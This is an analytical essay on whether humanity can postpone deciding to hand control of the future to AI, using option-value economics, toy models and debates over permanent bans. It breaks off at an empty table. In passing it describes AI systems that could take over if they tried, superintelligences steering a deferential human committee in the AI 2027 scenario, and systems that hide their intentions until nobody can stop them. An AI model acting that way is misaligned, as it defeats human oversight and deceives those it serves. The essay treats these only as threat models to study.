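# Can Humanity Decide Later Whether to Hand the Future to AI?

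## The claim that humanity can decide on AI succession later

AI succession means AI systems replacing humans as the ones who make the decisions that shape the long-run future. Handover is another word for the same event. A small group of writers and engineers, whom critics call successionists, would welcome it, because they expect AI systems to become wiser, kinder or happier than people. Others think it would be a catastrophe. A more cautious party does not rule a handover out but wants humans to stay in control for now, and its reason is that people could undo one of the two choices and not the other. Written out, this argument from unequal reversibility runs as follows:

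1. Nobody yet knows whether handing the future to AI systems would be good or terrible.
2. A civilization under human control keeps the choice. It can still hand over later.
3. A civilization that has handed over cannot take control back.
4. When people are this unsure, they should prefer the course that leaves the other one open, provided that waiting does not cost too much.
5. So humans should stay in control for now.

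Critics dispute several of these steps. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* challenges step 3 by suggesting that the AI systems might hand decisions back. Step 4 depends on what people lose by waiting, such as medicines that advanced AI might develop in time to help those who are now old. Even if step 3 is true and people lose little by waiting, the conclusion still needs step 2. If human control could also become permanent, the asymmetry between keeping control and handing it over, which the argument relies on, would shrink or disappear.

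### Who relies on the premise, and who doubts it

Writers usually give step 2 a sentence or less. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mostly about why successionist ideas spread, which Kulveit attributes to the relief they give people who fear the technology they are building. In an appendix of short counter-arguments, he writes that some future humanity may want a handover, but that humans are far from the limits of how wise they can become, individually or collectively, and should work on that first. He considers a handover by a "maxed-out competent" humanity after reflection very different from a "handover to moloch", Moloch being a nickname for competitive pressure that drives everyone to a result nobody wanted.

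Kulveit gives three reasons for not deciding now: people understand consciousness and value too poorly to know what a handover would destroy, most people want their children to inherit the future, and the present generation has no right to decide for everyone who might come after it. He gives no reason to think that a wiser future humanity would still have the choice. His argument about future generations also counts against making a handover permanently impossible, since that would be deciding for them too.

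The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, relies more heavily on the premise that humanity can decide later. He wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, including through hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. He allows that people may "eventually choose" to build more sovereign systems once science and governance are advanced enough, and asks that humanity as a whole make that decision deliberately. His plan thus needs a prohibition that can stop the world's richest companies but that a later generation can still lift. The premise also appears in forum debates, where one participant argued that people should put off the decision wherever they can, even if it takes them a million years, since nobody knows whether giving up control is acceptable. The long reflection, a proposed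 long period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, rests on the same assumption.

One reply in that forum debate was that humanity may not get a million years, or even a hundred. It held that human control could well end with people imposing narrow, fanatical values on everyone and then protecting those values against change, perhaps by direct mind control. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a more general argument. The essay accepts that people can keep power for a while and then turn it over, but argues that this doesn't make human power safer than AI power that might pass back to humans, because humans too have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. It also warns that short-term moves to prevent a handover lower the odds that one ever happens.

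That objection is legitimate but thinly supported. Bentham's Bulldog gives no cases of such lock-in, no estimate of how often it occurs and no account of how a temporary block would become a lasting one. Still, "staying in control" consists of particular laws, rulers, habits and technical programmes rather than neutral waiting, and any of these might outlast the reasons for it. Whether step 2 holds depends on how likely that is.

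### What succession is, and what it is not

Handing tasks to AI is not succession. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a decision-handoff, AI systems make the decisions, officially or in practice. In a trust-handoff, AI systems could do serious harm if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. Either kind can be small or large. His example of a small decision-handoff is letting an AI coding tool choose a program's file structure.

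Kokotajlo's large-scale example comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario he and colleagues published in 2025. In July 2028 of the scenario, a committee of humans formally commands an army of superintelligences, AIs that far exceed humans in nearly all intellectual work. The committee approves whatever the systems propose, including a treaty with their Chinese counterpart, because each time it objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why it was mistaken. Kokotajlo compares the committee to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the Vizier.

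Succession is a handoff of decisions at the largest scale, and it can happen while every constitution still names humans as the rulers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives a formal reason to distinguish succession from ordinary delegation. In its model, a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI agent weighs the agent's accuracy, how close its values are to their own, and the range of problems it can reach and solve. To be willing to delegate every possible decision, the person needs total trust in the agent's beliefs if the two share the same values, and near-perfect alignment if they do not. A hospital that lets an AI system manage drug doses has not agreed to delegate every decision to it.

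Once people have handed off trust but not decisions, they still make the big decisions, but their AI systems are capable enough to take over if they tried. People can then refuse a handover only for as long as the systems let them. Kokotajlo tentatively expects powerful actors to hand off trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and decisions too late, so this in-between state might last for some time.

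Succession is also distinct from extinction. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone and leave no successor, while a handover to AI could leave every human alive. Bentham's Bulldog proposes one such handover, in which humans keep the solar system and a generous share of resources while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. The same essay describes another, in which voting rights go to digital minds, which run on computers and may have interests that count morally. Digital minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions.

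### Chosen and unplanned handovers

Kulveit's contrast between a mature humanity and Moloch points to a distinction central to this question, between a chosen handover and an unplanned one. People make a chosen handover deliberately, after assessing it and while they are able to refuse. An unplanned handover results from many separate decisions, without anyone ever choosing it. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the broader pattern an evolutionary future, in which competition between actors moves the world in a direction that almost none of them would have picked. His example is farming, which spread under competitive pressure and which, he says, nobody chose.

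It may be hard to tell when humanity is handing control to AI. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels clearly like handing over trust. This doesn't worry Bentham's Bulldog, since older people pass society on to younger ones without any moment of decision, and the blogger expects some definite decisions anyway, such as whether to give AI systems control of the legal system. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* is more pessimistic, arguing that people who are losing their influence will probably feel fine about it because their culture will by then have taught them that giving the future to AI is right and counts as moral progress.

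If that is correct, asking people afterwards whether they chose the handover would not settle whether they did. The definition depends instead on whether anyone assessed the handover as a handover, and whether they could have stopped it. By that standard, the committee in *AI 2027* did not choose a handover, because it approved a treaty and then many other things without ever considering who should rule.

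### What the option requires

Here, "the option" means humanity's ability to hand the future to AI by choice at a later date. It has four requirements, and losing any one of them would end it.

People must have the technical capacity to build fit successors, which takes more than powerful AI. Bentham's Bulldog lists what to look for before handing over most critical decisions: strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, skill at moral philosophy, willingness to revise their own values, stable preferences, great intelligence, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. Most of that list concerns checking whether a system is fit. A civilization that could build a superintelligence but could not tell whether it was trustworthy or only pretending to be could still hand over the future, but it could not properly assess the successor first.

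People must also be willing to consider AI succession. They don't have to favour it, as long as they can propose it, study it and adopt it if the case is good. A society that treats the subject as unthinkable has lost this willingness, even if its engineers could already build the successors.

Some body or process must have both the legitimacy to decide and the power to enforce its decision. Even a worldwide vote would achieve little if the owners of the relevant machines ignored it.

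The last requirement is control over timing. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) argues that humankind should not build human-level machines unless they are demonstrably stable and obedient, but admits that arms races will make it hard to hold back. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, think that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but cannot prevent it. Building superintelligence is not the same as handing the future over to it. Still, if humans could postpone a handover but never refuse it, they could decide only when it happened.

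Five developments could take one or more of these away.

| Threat | Requirement it mainly removes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent taboos or bans | Willingness | People can no longer propose or study a handover; skills may fade too |
| Changed human values | Willingness | Later generations refuse, or accept, for reasons unconnected with the merits |
| Stable totalitarian rule | A body able to decide | One ruler or party decides for everyone, and nobody can remove it |
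| Lost technical capacity | Capacity | The knowledge, industry or people needed to build successors disappear |
| Competition that forces a handover | Control over timing | Rivals give up control piece by piece before anyone has assessed the result |

The first four could leave humans in charge forever with no way to hand over. Competition instead leads to a handover that happens too soon and without a decision. Either outcome defeats step 2, which requires that humanity be able to choose either option.

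Reducing the threats in one group can also increase those in the other. A ban that holds off competition may become a taboo, and so may the stigma that makes the ban easy to enforce. Showing that one threat is under control therefore does little to show that the option to decide later is safe.

### Humanity as a single decider

The phrase "humanity can decide later" presents humanity as a single agent. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) does this deliberately in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*. He asks readers to adopt the perspective of humanity itself, meaning the hundred billion people who have lived, the nearly eight billion alive and all those still to be born. He compares the species to a strong, careless adolescent who has to grow up without a guardian. He acknowledges that humanity "is not a coherent agent" and that people struggle to act together even when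 they obviously must. But this is true of every collective agent, and people still speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities.

This works well enough as a defence of moral language. Ord wants to ask what people could achieve together and what responsibilities they share, and neither question assumes that they will cooperate. Step 2 is a stronger claim, because it predicts that a decision will be possible. The comparison with companies and countries is weakest here. A company's board can sell it and a country's government can sign a treaty, but no office has the standing to accept or refuse an AI succession on behalf of all humanity.

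Speaking of humanity as one agent also hides how much more agreement a chosen handover needs than an unplanned one. Choosing a handover on behalf of humanity takes agreement among a great many people, while a single actor with a strong enough lead might bring about an unplanned one for everyone without any agreement. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* lists who might do the handing over: an AI company, a government, a coalition of governments, or humanity as a whole. Humanity would be the one deciding only in the last case.

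When one person keeps an option open, the same person later chooses, with more or less the same concerns. But the people who might decide on succession in three hundred years are not the people now proposing to wait, and they may share few of their values. The living would be leaving the decision to strangers. That may be the right thing to do, and Kulveit's hope for a wiser humanity gives a reason for it, but it is a bet on what those strangers will be like. It is also unclear who would belong to the "humanity" that decides. If digital minds exist by then and have interests that count, leaving them out of the decision would need a justification.

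### Delay and foreclosure

Foreclosure is any development that removes the option permanently, or for so long that the loss might as well be permanent. Examples are human extinction, an unplanned handover that humans could not reverse, and a taboo that never lifted. Lock-in is a related but wider idea: a state in which some feature of civilization, such as its values or its rulers, becomes extremely hard to change. Lock-in often causes foreclosure, but it doesn't have to. If a world somehow made permanent a rule to reconsider the question every fifty years, it would have locked in the option itself.

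A long delay, by contrast, preserves the option. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a course in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay would remove none of the four requirements, and its supporters hope it would strengthen the first. Much longer delays can also preserve the option. Ord estimates that a typical species lasts about a million years, and a 300-year ban would take up 0.03% of that time. People who die during a delay lose out, but those who come after them can still make the choice.

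The length of the wait matters less than whether people could still choose either way when it ended. A ban of three hundred years would only postpone the decision, provided that research continued, open argument was allowed and some assembly had the power to repeal it. Even a sixty-year ban might remove the choice if, by the end, the last people who knew how to test an AI system's motives had died and nobody was allowed to train others to do it.

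Repeatedly postponing a handover to AI can look much like deciding never to make one, even to the people doing it, and for a long time. Suppose that in 2040 the governments in the AI Futures Project's plan extend the pause by ten years because the safety evidence is not quite good enough, and that their successors do the same in 2050 and 2060. Each extension might be sensible, and none would be a decision never to hand over. But after enough of them, there might be nobody left who could decide to hand over.

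## What the option is worth and how quickly it can lose that worth

Being able to decide later is valuable even to people who have no idea yet what they will decide. Economists call this option value, the extra value of a course of action that leaves a choice open until more is known. They developed the idea for irreversible decisions about land and wildlife, such as clearing a forest, and worked out when waiting is worthwhile.

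### The economics of choices that nobody can undo

The idea goes back to two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Both dealt with things that people cannot restore once they have destroyed them. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) later set out the founding model in its simplest form. A planner must choose whether to develop or preserve a tract of land, first now and then in a second period. Development is permanent. The planner does not know how much development or preservation will be worth in the second period until that period begins.

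Planners often replace the unknown future benefits with their averages and pick the course with the higher one. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself among them, have done this. It is a mistake, because it settles the second period's choice with the first period's knowledge. A planner who preserves the land and then looks can pick the better course whichever way things turn out, and so earns the average of the larger benefit. By a theorem called Jensen's inequality, that can never be less than the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option value, which some economists call quasi-option value:

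option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, considers a forest that might become farmland, when nobody yet knows whether its ecological value will prove high or low. If people leave the forest standing for now, clearing it later is worth 140 in total in either case. Keeping it is worth 320 if its ecological value proves high and 60 if it proves low. If the two outcomes are equally likely, always keeping the forest averages 190, and always clearing it later yields 140. Waiting to learn its ecological value, then keeping the forest if the value is high and clearing it if the value is low, averages 230. That is 40 more than always keeping it, and the gain comes entirely from being able to act on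 what people learn.

None of that 40 remains if waiting teaches nothing. Fisher makes the point for investments in general: an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and what they learn has value only because the decision is still open. The decision-maker must also act on what they learn, a condition too obvious to state in a model with one rational planner.

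Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, and planners then weigh what is left against the costs in the usual way. Fisher and Hanemann were correcting a colleague who had confused option value, which is never negative in this model, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. People seem to follow the same logic, at least in experiments. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to know more before their next choice will commit less now.

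In the argument about succession, handing over to AI corresponds to clearing the forest, and keeping human control corresponds to leaving it alone. But a forest left alone can still be cleared later, whereas a handover may not remain possible under human control. Climate policy is a closer parallel because, as the OECD chapter points out, both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. Governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions, and they cannot undo the warming that happens while they wait for better science.

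Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish two ways of learning about an irreversible step, and the difference matters a great deal for AI. Sometimes people can learn without taking the step. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal plants in a forest while it stands. At other times people can learn only by taking the step, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. When people must act to learn, the case for some early action is stronger, and how much action is justified depends on how quickly the information comes in. If any amount of drilling revealed everything, a single exploratory well would be enough.

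Learning about a successor involves both kinds. Researchers can study how AI systems form their goals, or whether digital minds feel anything, without giving up control. But waiting might teach them very little about whether a system intends to behave differently once nobody can stop it, because such a system has every reason to behave well until then. Bentham's Bulldog wants to see a record in lower-stakes work before a handover. Building that record is something like drilling the exploratory well, and it helps to the extent that a system's behavior with a little power predicts what it would do with complete control.

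### A model of waiting

A small model can show how much foreclosure matters. Suppose that waiting itself costs nothing. Five quantities then decide the matter:

- q is the chance that a successor would be good. A good successor makes the future worth G and a bad one makes it worth B.
- H is what the future is worth if humans stay in control permanently.
- s is the chance that the option survives until people know enough to judge.
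- c is the chance that people who still have the option, and who could have a good successor, hand over to it.

For the moment, suppose also that later generations never hand over to a bad successor, and that foreclosure leaves a world worth H, no better or worse than the one people would have had if they had simply never handed over. Then:

handing over now = q·G + (1 − q)·B

waiting = H + s·c·q·(G − H)

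Waiting guarantees at least H, the value of human control. It also adds the difference between the value of a good successor and H, but only if a good successor is possible, the option to hand over control survives, and people use it.

If q = 0.3, G = 100, B = 0 and H = 20, handing over now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 20 + 24·s·c. Waiting would be worth 44 if the option were certain to survive and people were certain to use it well. It beats handing over now only if s·c is greater than 10/24, or about 0.42. If c were 1, the option would need only about a 42% chance of surviving.

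How long people can wait depends on the hazard rate, the chance per year that foreclosure happens if it has not happened already. At a constant hazard rate h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−h·t). With c = 1 and a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance falls to 0.42 after about 88 years. At 0.1% a year, this takes about 875 years. Five separate threats of 0.2% a year, each of which would look negligible on its own, would add up to a rate of 1%.

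Foreclosure may also leave a worse world than H. A tyranny that removed the choice would probably remove much else, so let F be what the foreclosed world is worth:

waiting = s·[H + c·q·(G − H)] + (1 − s)·F

If F is 5 and c is 1, waiting is worth 5 + 39·s. The option must then have at least a 64% chance of surviving for waiting to be worthwhile. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, its chance stays above that level for about 44 years, half the earlier figure, even though the successor and the people choosing are the same.

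### Which inputs matter most

All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured q, and people who agree on every fact about AI could still disagree over H. The inputs also favour succession, since they make an immediate gamble on a successor worth more than permanent human control. Changing them one at a time, with c kept at 1, gives very different limits:

| Change to the inputs | Handing over now is worth | The option's chance of survival must exceed | Years allowed at 1% a year |
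|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0.42 | 88 |
| Human control is worth less (H = 10) | 30 | 0.74 | 30 |
| Human control is worth more (H = 30) | 30 | 0 | No limit |
| Good successors are likelier (q = 0.5) | 50 | 0.75 | 29 |
| Good successors are less likely (q = 0.2) | 20 | 0 | No limit |
| A bad successor is worse than nothing (B = −15) | 19.5 | 0 | No limit |
| Foreclosure leaves a bad world (F = 5) | 30 | 0.64 | 44 |

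The result depends mainly on whether handing over now is worth more than permanent human control. If it is not, and losing the option does no harm beyond removing the choice, people lose nothing by waiting, whatever the hazard rate. Modest changes in q or B are enough to decide which is worth more. Anyone who thinks a bad successor would be a catastrophe, and not just a waste, should set B far below −15, which leaves no reason to hurry even if the option could easily be lost. The hazard rate matters most to people who already find an early handover attractive.

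The OECD chapter cites a similar finding from a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty about the forest's value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary value correctly.

The risk of foreclosure may change over time. If the hazard were 1% a year for fifty years and then vanished, the option's chance of survival would settle at 0.61, and people could then wait as long as they liked. Judgement will also improve gradually. Suppose people start out unable to recognize a good successor and close 5% of the remaining gap to perfect judgement each year, while the hazard stays at 1%. The best time to choose is after about 36 years, when the option has a 70% chance of having survived and c has reached 0.83. Waiting is then worth 34, compared with 30 for handing over at the start. If they close only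 2% of the gap each year, the best time is after 55 years, and waiting is worth 29.2, slightly less than handing over at the start. With the original inputs, the learning rate has to be about 2.3 times the foreclosure rate for waiting to be the better choice.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay can be better than acting now if people expect to choose better later, or if they expect the action itself to have improved by then. Engineers might learn to build better successors as well as to recognize them. If waiting raised q from 0.3 to 0.5, it would be worth 20 + 40·s·c, and the option would need only a 25% chance of surviving. At a 1% hazard, its chance of surviving would take 139 years to fall to that level.

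### Whether the option fails where people most need it

So far c has been a single number, which assumes that future people are equally likely to choose well in every kind of world. Critics have attacked the same assumption in a related argument, which holds that humanity should avoid extinction partly because a surviving humanity could choose to end later, whereas an extinct one could never return. Rozendal, in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a 2019 master's thesis, finds versions of this argument in the work of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that people who continue to exist always have the option of letting themselves go extinct. His claim is step 2 of the argument from unequal reversibility, applied to a different choice.

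In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz offered both a case for option value and a reason to think it small. They considered whether future people might decide not to settle space if they came to think that doing so would spread suffering. Those people might well know more and have had more time to think about ethics, so leaving the decision to them creates some option value. But they would need good values, a sound understanding of what space settlement would be like, and enough unselfishness and coordination to hold back against strong economic incentives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a little progress does not help, since option value appears only if people pass the threshold on all of these.

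Such requirements quickly lower c. If future people had an 80% chance of meeting each of three independent requirements, c would be about 0.51. In the succession model, the option would then need an 81% chance of surviving, which at a 1% hazard leaves 21 years instead of 88.

The objection goes beyond a low c. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that people decent enough to give up space settlement for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly decently anyway, and that most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not hold back. Rozendal reaches the same conclusion by sorting future humanities by whether they are able and willing to change course. Only those that are both have the option, and they are unlikely to be heading for disaster. The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* puts the objection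 as a question: if the inhabitants of a dystopia could reflect carefully and agree to end it, why would it be a dystopia?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example with invented numbers. Either good or indifferent agents will settle space, and careful reflection will support either a moral view focused on preventing suffering or a balanced one. Each possibility has a probability of one half. If indifferent agents settle space, the result is worth −100 on the suffering-focused view and −5 on the balanced one. If good agents do, it is worth −10 on the suffering-focused view and 100 on the balanced one. Good agents would choose not to settle space if reflection supported the suffering-focused view, turning −10 into 0, while indifferent agents would settle it either way. Averaged over the four combinations, the option adds 2.5. If both kinds of agent held back half the time whenever they should,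 it would add 14.4. More than four fifths of that value is lost because the agents who would produce the worst results are also the ones who wouldn't hold back. In a fuller model, where the value of the future ranged from −0.9 to 0.9 with 90% confidence, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07.

Succession changes this calculation because people in a good world can benefit from the option too. An option to end civilization is worth something only in bad worlds, where people are least likely to use it. But the model assumes that a good successor would be better than even a well-run human world, so people in a world worth 35 would still gain 65 by handing over to a successor worth 100.

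Suppose two human futures are equally likely. In one, people govern themselves well, H is 35 and c is 0.9. In the other, they govern themselves badly, H is 5 and c is 0.1. The averages are H = 20 and c = 0.5. If the option is certain to survive, the well-governed world gains 0.9 × 0.3 × 65, or 17.55, from keeping it, and the badly governed world gains 0.1 × 0.3 × 95, or 2.85. The average gain is 10.2. If H and c were unrelated, it would be 12. As the critics say, the badly governed world has more to gain and is less likely to gain it. But the connection lowers the average gain by only 15%, because the well-governed world's higher c makes up for most of the loss.

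This weakens the objection but does little to support the argument for waiting. Adding the gain of 10.2 to the average H of 20 makes waiting worth 30.2, barely more than the 30 from handing over now. Waiting stays ahead only while the option has at least a 98% chance of surviving, which is two years at a 1% hazard. If H and c were unrelated, it would stay ahead for 18 years. Poor choices in general reduce the gain more than the link between H and c does, since people who always chose correctly would gain 24. In the example, both worlds also have the same chance of keeping the option, although badly governed worlds are surely more likely to lose it. If the bad world lost it altogether, the average gain would fall to 8.8 and handing over now would be better.

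Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that option value depends on the kind of uncertainty involved. It is high when people are unsure which moral view is right and can expect their descendants to know better, and low when they doubt that their descendants will care. Much of the uncertainty about succession is of the first kind, such as whether digital minds are conscious or whether a society of them would be better than a human one. But leaving the choice to later rulers offers little comfort to someone whose main worry is that those rulers will be selfish. *The expected value of the long term future* makes a similar point about power, noting that not everyone has option value and that those who suffer are less likely to have it.

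Whether a choice is correct also depends on who is judging. A comment on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* describes machines that want only to fill the universe with paperclips, and that first reflect at length on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Their reflection would not reassure anyone with different values. The commenter thinks option value works best when the person who keeps the choice open will also make it. Someone who expects humanity's considered values to differ sharply from their own should use a low c, even if they expect humanity to reflect with great care.

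### Handing over to a bad successor

Until now the model has allowed people only one mistake, which is to refuse or miss a good successor. They could also hand over to a bad one. Let e be the chance that people who still have the option, and who are faced with a bad successor, accept it anyway. If foreclosure again leaves a world worth H, then:

waiting = H + s·[c·q·(G − H) − e·(1 − q)·(H − B)]

With the original inputs, waiting is worth 20 + s·(24c − 14e). For a careful civilization that accepts good successors 90% of the time and bad ones 10% of the time (c = 0.9, e = 0.1), waiting is worth 40.2 if the option survives. At a 1% annual hazard, that civilization has about 70 years before an immediate handover would have been better. If it accepts good successors 80% of the time and bad ones half the time, it has about 20 years. A civilization that has learned nothing and hands over regardless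 has c = 1 and e = 1, so waiting is worth 20 + 10·s. This is never more than the 30 from handing over at once, as Fisher's condition about learning would suggest.

This second mistake changes the objection about bad worlds. In the same two futures, suppose people accept bad successors as often as they miss good ones, so that e is 0.1 in the well-governed world and 0.9 in the badly governed one. The well-governed world now gains 15.1 from the option and the badly governed one loses 0.3, for an average gain of 7.4. If governance and judgement were unrelated, the average gain would be only 5. The link between bad rule and bad judgement now raises the average gain because a world worth 5 loses much less by accepting a worthless successor than a world worth 35 does. This is true whenever a successor is more likely to be bad than good. Waiting is still worth less than an immediate handover, at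 27.4 against 30, because people in the two worlds together choose correctly only half the time.

All of this assumes that a bad successor is worth 0. If it is worth −100, handing over now is worth −40. Waiting then looks far better by comparison, but having the option can do harm. Waiting is worth 20 + s·(24c − 84e). For a civilization that accepts 90% of good successors and 30% of bad ones, that is 16.4 if the option survives and 20 if it does not, so the civilization would be better off losing the option. One reader of the forum post on option value called this "option disvalue" and gave the example of an option to lose control and bring about a worst-case future.

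Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that an option can be worth less than nothing if the people who inherit it have worse values or worse judgement. They think this very unlikely for the narrow option they discuss, because people who gave up space settlement for altruistic reasons would hardly do so in exactly the cases where it was good. This argument doesn't apply to succession, because people could hand over to a bad successor for altruistic reasons if they had misjudged it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also note that a decision to hold back from space fails if a single agent goes ahead. The same may be true of a decision to refuse a successor, in which case e would depend on the least careful actor with the means to hand over.

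## Taboos and bans on machine minds that become permanent

A ban on building machine minds stops people from handing over to any AI successor, good or bad, for as long as it lasts. Few of the people who want such a ban want it to last forever. Anthony Aguirre hopes a later generation will be able to lift the restrictions he wants governments to impose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a global treaty of unlimited duration, but Nick Bostrom observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they too seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. The danger is that a restriction meant to be temporary outlasts the people who intended to lift it.

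### How a pause hardens

Stigma can hold back advanced AI before any law exists. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read for the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom said he had begun to worry about a "permafrost", a state in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He imagined the subject becoming so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it, leading to something close to a permanent ban. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year earlier, and he still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were. But he said that people follow the herd and might become more concerned than they should be. He also doubted that a civilization which decided to wait a thousand years would stay on track for that long. If he is right about that, even a temporary ban could foreclose the option, because the civilization that meant to lift it might not last long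 enough to do so.

Once a legislature has written the stigma against machine minds into law, the ban stays in force by default. Repealing it takes a sponsor, committee time and politicians willing to accept the blame if repeal leads to disaster.

After a ban, the people who could have argued for repeal find other work. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) gives the example of the Dickey Amendment, by which the US Congress in 1996 barred the Centers for Disease Control from spending money to "advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years because institutions avoided the subject without any enforcement. After a ban on advanced AI, engineers, investors and the researchers who study whether such systems are safe would leave the field in the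 same way, while the inspectors, whose jobs would depend on the ban, would stay.

An international ban adds another obstacle, because lifting it may require every party's consent. Suppose ten powers must all agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.8^10, or 11%. With five powers it is 33%. Both figures are below 42%, the minimum chance of the option surviving that made waiting worthwhile in the model of waiting with its original inputs.

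The voting rule matters more here than the powers' opinions. If any seven of the ten powers could lift the ban, the chance of lifting it would be 88%. If the ban instead expired unless all ten renewed it, and each had an 80% chance of wanting to, it would have only an 11% chance of surviving.

Governments' decisions may not be independent, which could raise or lower the chance of unanimity. Ten governments that all follow the same scientific evidence will tend to agree, which could push the chance as high as 80%. But a country that is behind in AI may refuse because its rivals are keen, and then the chance drops below 11%. A government that refuses at one conference will usually have the same reasons to refuse at the next, so holding five conferences would give less than the 43% chance of success expected if each had an independent 11% chance.

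Most real treaties also let a party withdraw. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests above ground requires three months' notice. A power that cannot get the ban lifted can therefore leave it, and its rivals would probably follow. The veto would then replace a joint decision with a race, and would not keep humans in charge forever.

### Postponing without deciding

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since without superintelligence everyone alive will die of age or disease. In his models, the best choice is usually a short pause once the technology exists. But he warns that a brief moratorium could go wrong if it "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or if governments extend it indefinitely without ever making it permanent.

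He describes two ways this could happen. One is hyperbolic discounting, the habit of weighing immediate consequences far more heavily than distant ones. Someone who resolves to go swimming may balk at the cold water, and a constant discount rate could explain this only if it were around 50% a minute. Similarly, the people in charge of a launch could think "not today" on the chosen date, pick a new date, and then put it off again.

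A ban can also become permanent without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very sick. They are better off waiting, perhaps for decades. By then, others who are neither very old nor very sick will have replaced them, and will have their own reasons to wait.

Bostrom does not work out how long this could last, but his simplest model allows a rough calculation. In it, people should keep waiting while the risk that a launch ends in catastrophe is above

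(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is a person's chance per year of dying before the launch, m₁ is the chance per year after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left now and would have 1,400 after a successful launch. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. A project that starts with a 20% risk should then go ahead in less than a year.

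Healthy forty-year-olds in a rich country have only about a 0.2% chance of dying in a given year, so their threshold is far lower, at 1.2%. If forty-year-olds always make the decision, the risk takes 27 years to fall that far. If the same people stayed in charge as they aged, they would launch after roughly 15 years, because their chance of dying would rise. Replacing them with new forty-year-olds therefore delays the launch by about 12 years.

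People who decide by their own expected lifespan would eventually stop waiting. If safety work stalls, the level of risk they would accept rises, because more waiting would make the system little safer. A permanent delay would require each generation to apply a different standard, such as proof that the system is safe.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent indefinite procrastination, because several actors who could each launch would put pressure on one another. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Of the kinds of pause he compares, a tightly enforced global ban seems to him especially likely to become permanent. Even so, a pause that ends through competition doesn't let humanity choose when to end it. The first rival to give way sets the date, whether or not anyone has finished assessing the successor.

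### What happened to earlier moratoria

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) divided past moratoria on technology into those that authorities quickly lifted and those that they later turned into indefinite bans. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions on advanced AI that delay its spread by more than ten years compared with laissez-faire and have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever. By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking.

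A moratorium that governments repealed after fifteen years could meet both conditions, so the estimate is not the probability that the option is lost for good. Barnett separately suggests that a pause might become permanent if people under a stable world government came, over centuries, to see technological stasis as "natural and desirable". He does not find this particularly plausible.

He expects extensions mainly because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. The feared systems would hide their intentions even under close examination. If governments demand proof before they lift a pause, he doubts that anyone could supply it in decades, or perhaps even centuries. Lifting the pause would also become more frightening over time, because better computers and algorithms would accumulate and make a sudden jump in AI abilities more likely.

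The cases on which Barnett relies are messier than his two groups suggest:

| Restriction | Barnett's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
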